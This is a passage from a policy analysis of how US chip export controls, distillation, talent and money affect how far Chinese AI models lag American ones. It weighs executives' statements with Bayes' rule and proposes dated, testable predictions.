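But a country's position depends on its best developer, so having many well-supplied developers helps. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of having a frontier model at any given time, independently of the others. A country with five would have at least one frontier model 87% of the time, compared with 56% for a country with two. If the controls reduced the number of well-supplied Chinese developers, they could have widened the gap even though chips don't guarantee success for any single company. A shortage of capital could have had the same effect.

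OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have released most of the leading models since 2023, all had large amounts of compute, which fits the view that a developer needs plenty of chips to lead, even if chips alone aren't enough. But they also had far more money than their Chinese rivals and could pay researchers more, so their success can't show how much of their lead came from chips.

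## Whose statements about chip shortages deserve belief?

AI executives know better than outsiders whether a lack of chips has held their companies back, but most of them gain something from the answer they give. Tencent's executives are the most credible, because they have often told investors things that made the company look worse, and its spending fits what they said. Their statements are good evidence that Tencent lacked chips in 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence that US export controls were the only reason or that the shortage set Chinese models back by any particular number of months.

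### What speakers gain by being believed

| Speaker | Usual claim | What the speaker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of Chinese start-ups | Compute is our main limit | An excuse for delays, and help from investors or the state |
| Tencent and Alibaba | We are short of chips but can cope | An excuse for slow growth that doesn't alarm shareholders |
| Huawei | China can manage without American chips | Sales of its own chips |
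| Nvidia | The controls have failed | Permission to sell to China |
| Anthropic | The controls work and should be tighter | Weaker competitors |
| US officials | Our policy is working | Credit for the policy |
| Chinese officials | The controls can't stop China | Less reason for Washington to keep them |

A founder who wants state support has a reason to claim a chip shortage, but may really be short of chips. How much the claim should count as evidence depends on whether the founder would have made it even with plenty of chips.

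### How far one statement should move us

In March 2026 Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told reporters that the company had invested less in 2025 than it planned because it had trouble getting advanced AI chips. Reuters (2026) put the year's capital spending at about 79 billion yuan, barely more than the 77 billion of 2024. Either Tencent wanted more chips and couldn't get them, or it chose to spend less and used the shortage as an excuse. Bayes' rule gives the effect of Lau's statement on the odds:

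odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | real shortage) / P(statement | no shortage)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose we start at even odds, and Lau would have blamed chips with 80% probability if the shortage was real and 20% if it wasn't. The ratio is 4, so the probability of a real shortage rises from 50% to 80%. If he would have blamed chips 60% of the time without a shortage, the ratio is only 1.33 and the probability rises to 57%. If he was equally likely to blame chips either way, the probability stays at 50%.

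These probabilities are invented, but there is some evidence about which case is closer to the truth. On Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst noted that global competitors were putting 80–100% of their operating cash flow into AI, compared with about 35% at Tencent, and that many of them now had less free cash. Lau could have presented Tencent's low spending as discipline, which would have been more flattering. Tencent also had net cash of 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March, almost twice its capital spending for 2025, so it wasn't short of money. Both facts make a ratio well above 1 plausible.

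Lau's statement is much less useful for deciding which government was responsible. Washington and Beijing both restricted the H20 in 2025, and it is far safer for a Chinese executive to publicly blame Washington than Beijing. So Lau would probably have blamed American restrictions, or unspecified "constraints", no matter which government had limited Tencent's supply more.

We also can't multiply by the ratio again each time Tencent repeats the claim, because if Lau's first statement was an excuse, his second probably is too.

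### Tencent's changing account

Tencent has not always said it was short of chips, which makes its later complaints more informative. In 2023, Lau was content with its stockpile of H800s. Two years later, he blamed a lack of chips for slow cloud growth but said Tencent had enough GPUs for internal use, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*. In May 2026, an executive said that Tencent Cloud hadn't had enough GPUs to begin serving outside demand. The call transcript attributes this statement to the chairman, Ma Huateng, but Yicai Global's *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* attributes it to the chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, who is more likely to have said it.

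In November 2026, after Washington's new rule on remote access, Lau went further and said that training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer to release, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). This statement went against Tencent's interest because it gave customers a reason to choose another developer's model. He softened it by adding that the restrictions hurt every Chinese company and that domestic chips could fully support inference.

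Mitchell said on the same call that he had not yet seen the restrictions hurt the cloud business, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. A year earlier, the cloud business had suffered but the models had not. Domestic chips could explain the reversal, since Tencent says they now run its models efficiently but does not say they train them efficiently. Or Mitchell may have been speaking only about the newest restrictions.

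Legal liability makes some of these statements more reliable than others. A listed company risks action by regulators and shareholders if it misstates its past spending, but it has much more freedom with forecasts. Lau's account of 2025 therefore deserves more weight than his prediction that China's chip supply will catch up. Tencent also warns investors on its calls that its information about general market conditions comes from outside sources, which is a reason to trust Lau more on Tencent's own chips than on other companies' chips.

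He has also named a cause other than chips for the performance of Tencent's models. In May he credited the improvement in its Hunyuan 3 model to a complete overhaul of the team, the infrastructure and the data pipeline. If the overhaul did help, poor organisation probably caused some of the earlier weakness.

### Good and bad news from Alibaba

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November 2026 that the new American rule would affect the next year's products, and that Alibaba might scale back its long-term plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres. He said that cloud revenue, which had just grown by 53%, might grow by 30–45% (*AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). But he also called domestic computing power "faster than we expected", and said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on its own chips (*China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic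 Computing Power*, Yicai Global, 2026).

The bad news is more believable, though Wu had some reason to give it. Alibaba's shares had fallen by about 43% since the start of the year, and it is more comfortable to blame slower growth on an American rule than on weak demand. Wu's remark that demand still exceeded supply is also less damaging to Alibaba than it seems, since analysts at the bank Mizuho thought scarce compute might support its cloud prices and profit margins, according to 凤凰网.

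The good news deserves more skepticism because Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had confidentially applied to list its shares, and praise for its chips could raise its value. Others can at least check Wu's prediction that these chips will fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. It also helps to read the original words, because reports of the growth target differ. 凤凰网 describes 30–45% as a cut, while Yicai Global says the target "remains" there.

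### Founders and researchers

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said much the same thing to different audiences. In July 2024 he complained about the chip ban in an interview with a Chinese media outlet, which MR Online translated. 冀 (2026) reports in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* that Liang told investors in July 2026 that his team knew what to do and how to train its models, but that compute was the real limit.

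The second statement adds little, because DeepSeek was raising money at the time, and a founder in that position would want investors to believe that more compute is all the company needs. Liang's actions are better evidence. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money, but by October 2026 DeepSeek had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round, which observers expected it to spend mainly on computing infrastructure. If DeepSeek can now buy a lot more compute with more money, chip rules are no longer its only limit.

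Several of his competitors spoke at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In the translated transcript, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, says American compute is 10 to 100 times China's. That looks too high for the two countries as a whole. If American users hold three quarters of the 18 million or so H100e outside China, they have about five to eight times as much compute as Chinese developers. Lin could still be right about OpenAI compared with his own team.

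Lin also said that meeting delivery requirements consumed most of his team's compute, while American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research. He knew this first-hand, and saying it didn't flatter his employer. His statement supports the view that scarcity has limited research at Alibaba, although Alibaba also chose to put customers first.

Lin put the chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his answer as less than 20%. The difference is small, but it makes a hedged guess look like a firmer prediction.

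Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. Chinese AI companies, including his, had just listed shares in Hong Kong, raising more than $1 billion that month, according to Tom's Hardware. That gave Tang a reason to sound optimistic, which makes his warning more credible. But pessimism can also attract help, and the moderator closed the discussion by calling for more capital and compute for Chinese AI. Tang's argument was also about open models, not chips. He said that China's success with them made the gap look smaller than it was, because most American models were closed.

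Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic. He named chipmaking machines and software as bottlenecks, but thought China's shortage of people willing to take big research risks mattered more. In September 2024 another panel, which included an Alibaba vice-president, listed funding and talent alongside chips (Caixin Global (2024)). Chinese insiders often name domestic causes too, even when they could blame Washington without much risk, which is some evidence that the controls are not the whole explanation.

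Z.ai and MiniMax provided more reliable evidence when they listed their shares and disclosed their spending on research compute, since companies can face legal action over false figures. The risk warnings in listing documents are less useful because lawyers have good reason to include every plausible danger. A Chinese AI company would warn about chip restrictions whether or not they had hurt it.

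### Chip sellers and governments

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has sounded more confident as his company has had more AI chips to sell. In late 2024 he said that Huawei was still struggling under sanctions (Fortune (2024)). By June 2025 he was saying that China could shrug off American controls (Lim (2025)), and he was still playing down the shortage that December (Caixin Global (2025)). Huawei's position may have improved, but Ren would want customers to think so even if it hadn't, which makes his earlier admission more informative.

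The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, put Ren's June interview on its front page, so his optimism is also evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear. But he also warned in the interview that without basic research "we'll never catch up with the U.S." (Schneider 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*).

Nvidia's financial disclosures deserve more trust than Jensen Huang's opinions about policy, because investors can hold the company to account when it writes off unsold H20s or forecasts its revenue from China, but nobody can hold Huang to account for calling the controls a failure. At a Chinese trade fair around the time Washington lifted its H20 ban, he predicted that AI would soon do cognitive work better than most humans (Geopolitechs' *Jensen Huang’s Fireside Chat with Wang Jian at the Chain Expo*). That prediction is good advertising for Nvidia's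 chips, but it doesn't show how many chips China lacks.

Anthropic's most credible statement is its admission that Chinese labs lack the money for the compute they need, because that admission helps its case least.

Officials are more believable when they admit a problem or when somebody with different interests agrees. The former US officials who told CSIS about the flaw in the first chip rule were admitting a failure, though their account also helps justify the stricter rule that followed. Howard Lutnick's statement that Beijing had blocked the H200 let Washington blame China for the lack of sales, but Nvidia, which badly wanted those sales, also expected no revenue from them.

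### What companies do

A company's actions are harder to fake than its statements because they cost money. Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was negative 13.8 billion yuan, but would have been positive 37.6 billion without its prepayments for compute, which therefore came to about 51 billion (AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* (2026)). In the third quarter its capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025. We would expect this if Tencent had the money in 2025 and was waiting for chips.

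Spending is still an imperfect guide. Tencent's demand for compute had grown too, and Lau said equipment prices were high. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba's capital spending rose by 60% in the same quarter, partly because chip components cost more.

Comparing prices can distinguish the effect of the controls from that of a worldwide shortage. A shortage raises prices for everyone, so if Chinese buyers pay more than others for the same chip, the premium reflects the cost and risk of smuggling it. The scale of smuggling suggests that buyers have paid enough to make the risk worthwhile, but a reliable series of prices inside and outside China would be much better evidence.

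Foreign rentals are one such clue. The Business Times relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. After the November rule, Asian data centres began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. The drop fits the loss of Chinese customers who had been renting a lot of compute, but one short price series can't establish the cause.

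DeepSeek's rationing is more visible but harder to interpret. In mid-November 2026 it imposed daily limits on free users, cut their maximum input to about 40,000 characters and closed some inactive conversations, citing "insufficient computing power" (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026)). It had suffered at least five partial outages since the start of October, one lasting five hours. 冀 reports that weekly use of its V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, had almost quadrupled in two months, from 15.8 trillion to 59.2 trillion tokens.

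The shortage was probably real, but the new American rule is unlikely to have caused it. Users reported the limits on 16 November, the day Washington announced the rule and three days before it took effect. DeepSeek was also offering its service for free, and any company that does so may have to ration it. App users could not pay for more, while the paid service for developers had separate limits. Developers had found signs in the website's code that DeepSeek might introduce a paid plan, which would give it another reason to limit free use.

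Training on Chinese chips is also ambiguous evidence of a shortage. In January 2026 Z.ai presented GLM-Image as China's first model trained entirely on domestic chips, according to TrendForce. A developer might do this because it can't get Nvidia's chips, because Beijing wants it to, or because it makes good publicity. GLM-Image generates pictures, so it is weak evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for training a flagship language model. If Alibaba moves its main Qwen models to its own chips while better foreign ones are legally available and Beijing allows their purchase, lack of access will no longer be a good explanation.

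### Why a shortage doesn't prove that the controls matter

American developers also run short of chips, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, even though export controls don't restrict them. Almost any AI company would use more compute if it had it, so the statement "we need more chips" is little evidence either way about whether the controls are responsible.

A more useful statement would show that a company had the money, tried to buy chips at the price others paid, and was refused. Tencent's account of 2025 comes closest, but Beijing may have been responsible for some of the refusals. Until late 2026, Tencent also complained mainly about the effect on its cloud business rather than on its models.

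Lau's warning about Tencent's next model is the clearest statement by a named executive that restrictions will delay training. Anonymous accounts describe similar trouble at Z.ai and Moonshot. But Lau did not say how many months the delay would last, and other companies made the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026.

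## Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers will be able to test Lau's warning about Tencent's next model over the coming year. But a late model would not by itself show that chips were the cause, because every explanation of the gap allows for late models. Researchers need results that the explanations predict differently.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The five positions in the policy debate draw on four explanations of why Chinese models trail American ones by some months. Chinese developers may be short of chips, and would be closer to the frontier if they had more. They may be catching up mainly through distillation, so that access to American models matters most. The lag may be steady because a follower needs a few months to reproduce whatever the leader has just achieved. Or the gap may come from differences in talent and money, in which case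 Chinese developers would trail even if they could buy any chip.

The table shows what we should expect if each were the main explanation. A held-out test is one whose tasks no developer has seen.

| The gap | Compute binds | Distillation drives the catching up | Imitation sets a steady lag | Talent and money decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After tighter chip rules | Starts growing a year or more later and keeps growing | Hardly changes | Grows a little, then levels off | Hardly changes |
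| After looser chip rules | Shrinks, a year or more later | Hardly changes | Shrinks a little, but not below the time that copying takes | Shrinks only if developers can afford more chips |
| After better safeguards against distillation | Hardly changes | Grows with the next models | Hardly changes, since methods still spread | Hardly changes |
| On held-out tests | About the same as on public tests | Larger than on public tests | About the same as on public tests | About the same as on public tests |
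| In compute-heavy skills | Larger than in other skills | Larger only where American models withhold answers | Larger while the skill is new | Depends on each developer's staff and budget |
| Stays at a few months (uninformative) | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

A stable lag is consistent with all four explanations, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The same is true of a single Chinese model that comes unusually close to the frontier.

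The sharpest contrast is between chip rules, which take a year or more to show up in new models, and better safeguards against distillation, which can affect the next batch of training data.

Held-out tests are less decisive than the table suggests, because models tuned to public benchmarks would also do worse on them, even if their developer had never distilled anything. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing results on held-out tasks that American models answer with results on held-out tasks that they refuse. Distillation should leave a model weak mainly on the refused tasks, while tuning to public benchmarks should leave it weak on both kinds.

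Researchers have to decide which skills are compute-heavy before they look at Chinese models' scores. Otherwise they could call any weak area compute-heavy. One way to choose is to test a family of models that one developer trained in several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and pick the tasks where size makes the most difference.

DeepSeek's latest fundraising provides a separate test of whether money is the main constraint. If it is, DeepSeek should gain on other Chinese developers over the next year or two. If compute is the main constraint, DeepSeek will struggle to turn the money into better models. The test can't distinguish between these explanations if DeepSeek manages to buy a lot of chips, because both would then predict improvement.

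### Three changes in chip supply

A natural experiment is an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can study it almost like a planned experiment. Three changes in US policy since 2025 might qualify, but a change also has to be large enough to notice, and two of the three were too small.

The table applies the earlier conversion from compute to months. It assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year and that Chinese developers have 2.8 million H100e.

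| Policy change | Compute involved | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales stop, April to July 2025 | About 65,000 H100e lost | 3 days longer |
| H200 sales, August to October 2026 | About 96,000 H100e gained | 4–5 days shorter |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Up to 1 million H100e lost | Up to 2 months longer |

Benchmark scores are far too imprecise to detect a difference of a few days.

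Chinese customers had bought H20s equivalent to about 224,000 H100s in roughly a year, so the three-and-a-half-month interruption in sales deprived them of the equivalent of about 65,000 H100s. Sales did not recover afterwards, partly because Beijing banned purchases. By the same calculation, a full year without H20s would have set China back about ten days, and the US and Chinese governments would share the responsibility.

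The timing is a problem too. Washington acted after DeepSeek-R1 had come unusually close to the frontier. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so the gap would probably have widened after R1 whatever Washington did. The gap had widened by December 2025, but that was too early for the loss of H20s to have affected a new model much.

**The H200 permission.** In January, Washington agreed to consider exports of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Sales began later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) identifies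 the chips as H200s.

If each chip cost $25,000, about the price of an H100, Nvidia sold roughly 96,000, about a ninth of the 890,000 that the January rule might have allowed. The sales made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, compared with the 20–25% that China and other restricted destinations once contributed. Any sales in earlier quarters would raise the total.

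Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November. She did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200s that arrived are unlikely to affect Chinese models before the second half of 2027. Researchers would also need to know which developers got them, since 96,000 chips add little to China's total computing capacity but could transform a single laboratory's.

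### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule is a much better experiment because it could affect far more compute. Chinese developers would be set back by about two months if they lost all the compute they rent abroad, or by 1.4 to 3.4 months under other assumptions about how fast effective compute grows.

Those rentals grew under a long-standing exemption. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover the sale of computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule sharply narrows that exemption. Morrison Foerster notes that it applies even when a data centre that first served other customers later gives Chinese companies more compute than the threshold allows.

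The rule's timing was partly due to events unrelated to the gap, which makes it a better test of the effect of export controls. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. But Chinese progress may also have influenced the decision, because the White House had already accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

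Chinese developers could also have known the rule was coming, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on it before BIS published it. A developer that expected to lose its rented chips could have rushed to finish a training run, which would make its next model look better than its later ones.

Nobody yet knows how much compute Chinese developers will lose. Some operators that already serve them may get licences by the mid-February 2027 deadline, and others may ignore it. A Chinese company could also spread its rentals over many small, unlinked data centres, which might work for serving users but would be a poor way to train a large model.

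### Two late models

Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a Reuters source in a story carried by The Business Times. The remote-access rule can't have caused that delay, because it took effect on 19 November and a model of 3 trillion parameters takes months to train.

This is some evidence that distillation matters, but the source said only "partly". Older chip rules may also have contributed, since Z.ai might have trained the model faster with more chips. The ordinary difficulties of building a much bigger model may have contributed too.

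Any further delay will be harder to interpret. Z.ai missed November and then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If GLM-5.5 launches in March 2027, the safeguards and the rule may both have delayed it, and the date alone won't show how much each contributed.

Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirmed this, Z.ai would have found a partial substitute for a bigger training run, and the delay to GLM-5.5 would matter less for the gap.

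Moonshot faces the same two pressures. Constantin reports that, according to a person familiar with the company, safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot has since turned to Google's and Meta's models. If those models are good substitutes, the safeguards will have little lasting effect, even if distillation matters a great deal. The effect would be clearer if all four companies tightened their safeguards at about the same time.

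Moonshot also depends heavily on rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot's usual six-month interval between models would put Kimi K4 in January 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, it expects that interval to at least double, which would put K4 in July 2027 or later. The forecast comes from unnamed people who may prefer to blame Washington for a late model, but outsiders can check it.

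We would learn little about the rule from a K4 released in January, because Moonshot could have trained nearly all of it before the February deadline. Models it trains after that date will be more informative.

### Comparing developers by exposure

Comparing individual Chinese developers could separate the two pressures, which affect some developers more than others but can't be told apart in China's overall progress. The developers that relied most on chips rented abroad should now fall furthest behind if chips are the main constraint, or those that distilled most if distillation matters more.

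| Developer | Dependence on chips abroad | Dependence on distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High. It rents abroad to train its models | Probably high. Anthropic linked it to more than 23 million exchanges with Claude in September |
| Z.ai | Lower, but not zero. It has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips | Probably high. Safeguards reportedly delayed GLM-5.5 |
| Alibaba | Mixed. It reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysia but also makes its own | Possibly high. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges |
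| DeepSeek | Unclear. It trained V3 on its own H800s | Probably lower. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges in February |

Moonshot and Z.ai are the most useful pair to compare, since both seem to distil a lot but Moonshot rents more compute. As an invented example, suppose that Moonshot rented 80% of its training compute abroad and Z.ai 30%, that both lost all of that rented compute, and that the safeguards hurt them equally. Suppose also that over the next year Moonshot's lag grew by six months and Z.ai's by three.

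Moonshot's exposure was 50 percentage points higher than Z.ai's, and its setback was three months longer. If the damage from the rule is proportional to exposure, the rule set Moonshot back 80/50 × 3 = 4.8 months and Z.ai 30/50 × 3 = 1.8 months. The remaining 1.2 months for each company would be due to the safeguards and anything else that affected all Chinese developers.

Real developers won't fit this example exactly. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. If it succeeds in Europe, it will lose less compute than the comparison assumes. If it buys chips that Z.ai would otherwise have bought, the rule will hurt Z.ai as well, and the difference between the two developers will understate the total damage. Z.ai is also exposed to the rule itself, since Reuters' source expected the rule to delay GLM-5.5.

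Chinese developers learn from one another's open models too, so a delay at Moonshot could slow Z.ai's work. This would also make the rule's effect look smaller than it is.

Release dates are a poor measure for this comparison. A developer can keep releasing smaller models while its flagship is late, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4. A better method is to record each developer's best score every month and average its lag over a full release cycle. Doubling the interval between releases from six months to twelve would then add three months to a developer's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

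### How much should one result change our minds?

Suppose we give each of the four explanations a 25% chance of being the main one, then check whether Moonshot's average lag grows by at least three months more than Z.ai's in 2027. The second column below contains invented probabilities of that result under each explanation, and the other columns follow from Bayes' rule.

| Main explanation | Probability of the result | Belief if it happens | Belief if it does not |
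|---|---|---|---|
| Compute binds | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| Distillation drives the catching up | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Imitation sets a steady lag | 20% | 17% | 29% |
| Talent and money decide | 10% | 8% | 32% |

The overall probability of the result is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.30, of which compute contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the result occurs, the probability that compute is the binding constraint rises from 25% to 0.15 / 0.30 = 50%. If it does not occur, that probability falls to 14%.

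The answer is sensitive to the figure for distillation. Moonshot may depend on distillation more than Z.ai does, in which case the safeguards could produce the same result without the chip rule. If we raise the probability of that result under distillation from 30% to 60%, compute and distillation both end at 40%. Researchers therefore need to know how much each developer distils, as well as where its chips are.

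Even if we were 50% confident that compute is the main explanation, we still wouldn't know how many months the controls added to the gap. The 50% is the probability that the explanation is right, not the share of the gap that the controls caused.

### The most useful missing data

Four kinds of data would help more than further statements from executives or officials.

- *Cloud customer records.* Data-centre operators could narrow the wide range of estimates for rented chips by reporting how much compute each Chinese customer used before and after November 2026. BIS may soon have part of this information, because licence applicants will have to describe their customers. It could publish totals without naming anyone.

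- *Disclosures of training compute.* Spending figures like those from Z.ai and MiniMax are not enough. A disclosure would have to give the number and type of chips, their location, and how much of the work went into failed runs and experiments. American developers would need to disclose the same things, since the comparison depends on both sides.

- *Neutral held-out tests.* An organisation with no stake in the export controls, unlike CAISI, could keep a set of tasks secret, give them to every major model on release, and publish all the scores. It should keep some of the tasks for several years, so that a change in the tests can't look like a change in the gap.

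- *Flagship models trained wholly on Chinese chips.* Alibaba may produce one in 2027 if its own chips develop as it expects. The best test would be to train the same model on Chinese and Nvidia chips and compare the time, cost and score. This would show how much worse the Chinese chips are in practice, though not how many of them China can make.

### What would count against each side?

Supporters who think the controls add several months to the gap and critics who think they add little can both commit to dated predictions now. The thresholds proposed below use the backward-looking gap on a broad index such as Epoch AI's. They apply only if Chinese developers lose at least half of their rented compute by the end of February 2027 and don't replace it.

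| Test | Would count against supporters | Would count against critics |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's flagships | Two major releases between March and December 2027, each no more than five months behind | No Kimi K4 by 31 July 2027, while less exposed developers keep to their usual intervals |
| Growth in average lag from 2026 to March–December 2027 | Less than one month more for exposed developers than for others | At least three months more for exposed developers than for others |
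| Best Chinese model released in the second half of 2027 | No more than four months behind | At least nine months behind |

The condition about lost compute prevents supporters from blaming leaks after the fact. If Chinese developers keep most of their rented chips, a small gap in 2027 will be evidence of weak enforcement but will provide little evidence about the value of compute.

The comparison between more and less exposed developers deserves the most weight because better safeguards, new American breakthroughs and a change in the index would affect most Chinese developers at once. The size of the national gap is weaker evidence because a single American breakthrough could widen it. The best Chinese models released since January 2025 have trailed by about four to eight months at release, so a nine-month gap would be unusual, but critics could fairly reject it as evidence if more and less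 exposed developers had fallen behind equally.

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had effective safeguards against distillation by March 2027, and the gap on held-out tests had grown by less than a month by the end of that year, distillation would be very unlikely to be the main reason Chinese models keep up. If the gap had grown by three months or more even for Chinese developers that rent few chips abroad, the safeguards would explain the growth better than the remote-access rule.

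Results between these thresholds would be weak evidence. For example, if the exposed developers' relative lag grew by two months, the rule could be the cause, or one model could have come out late by chance.
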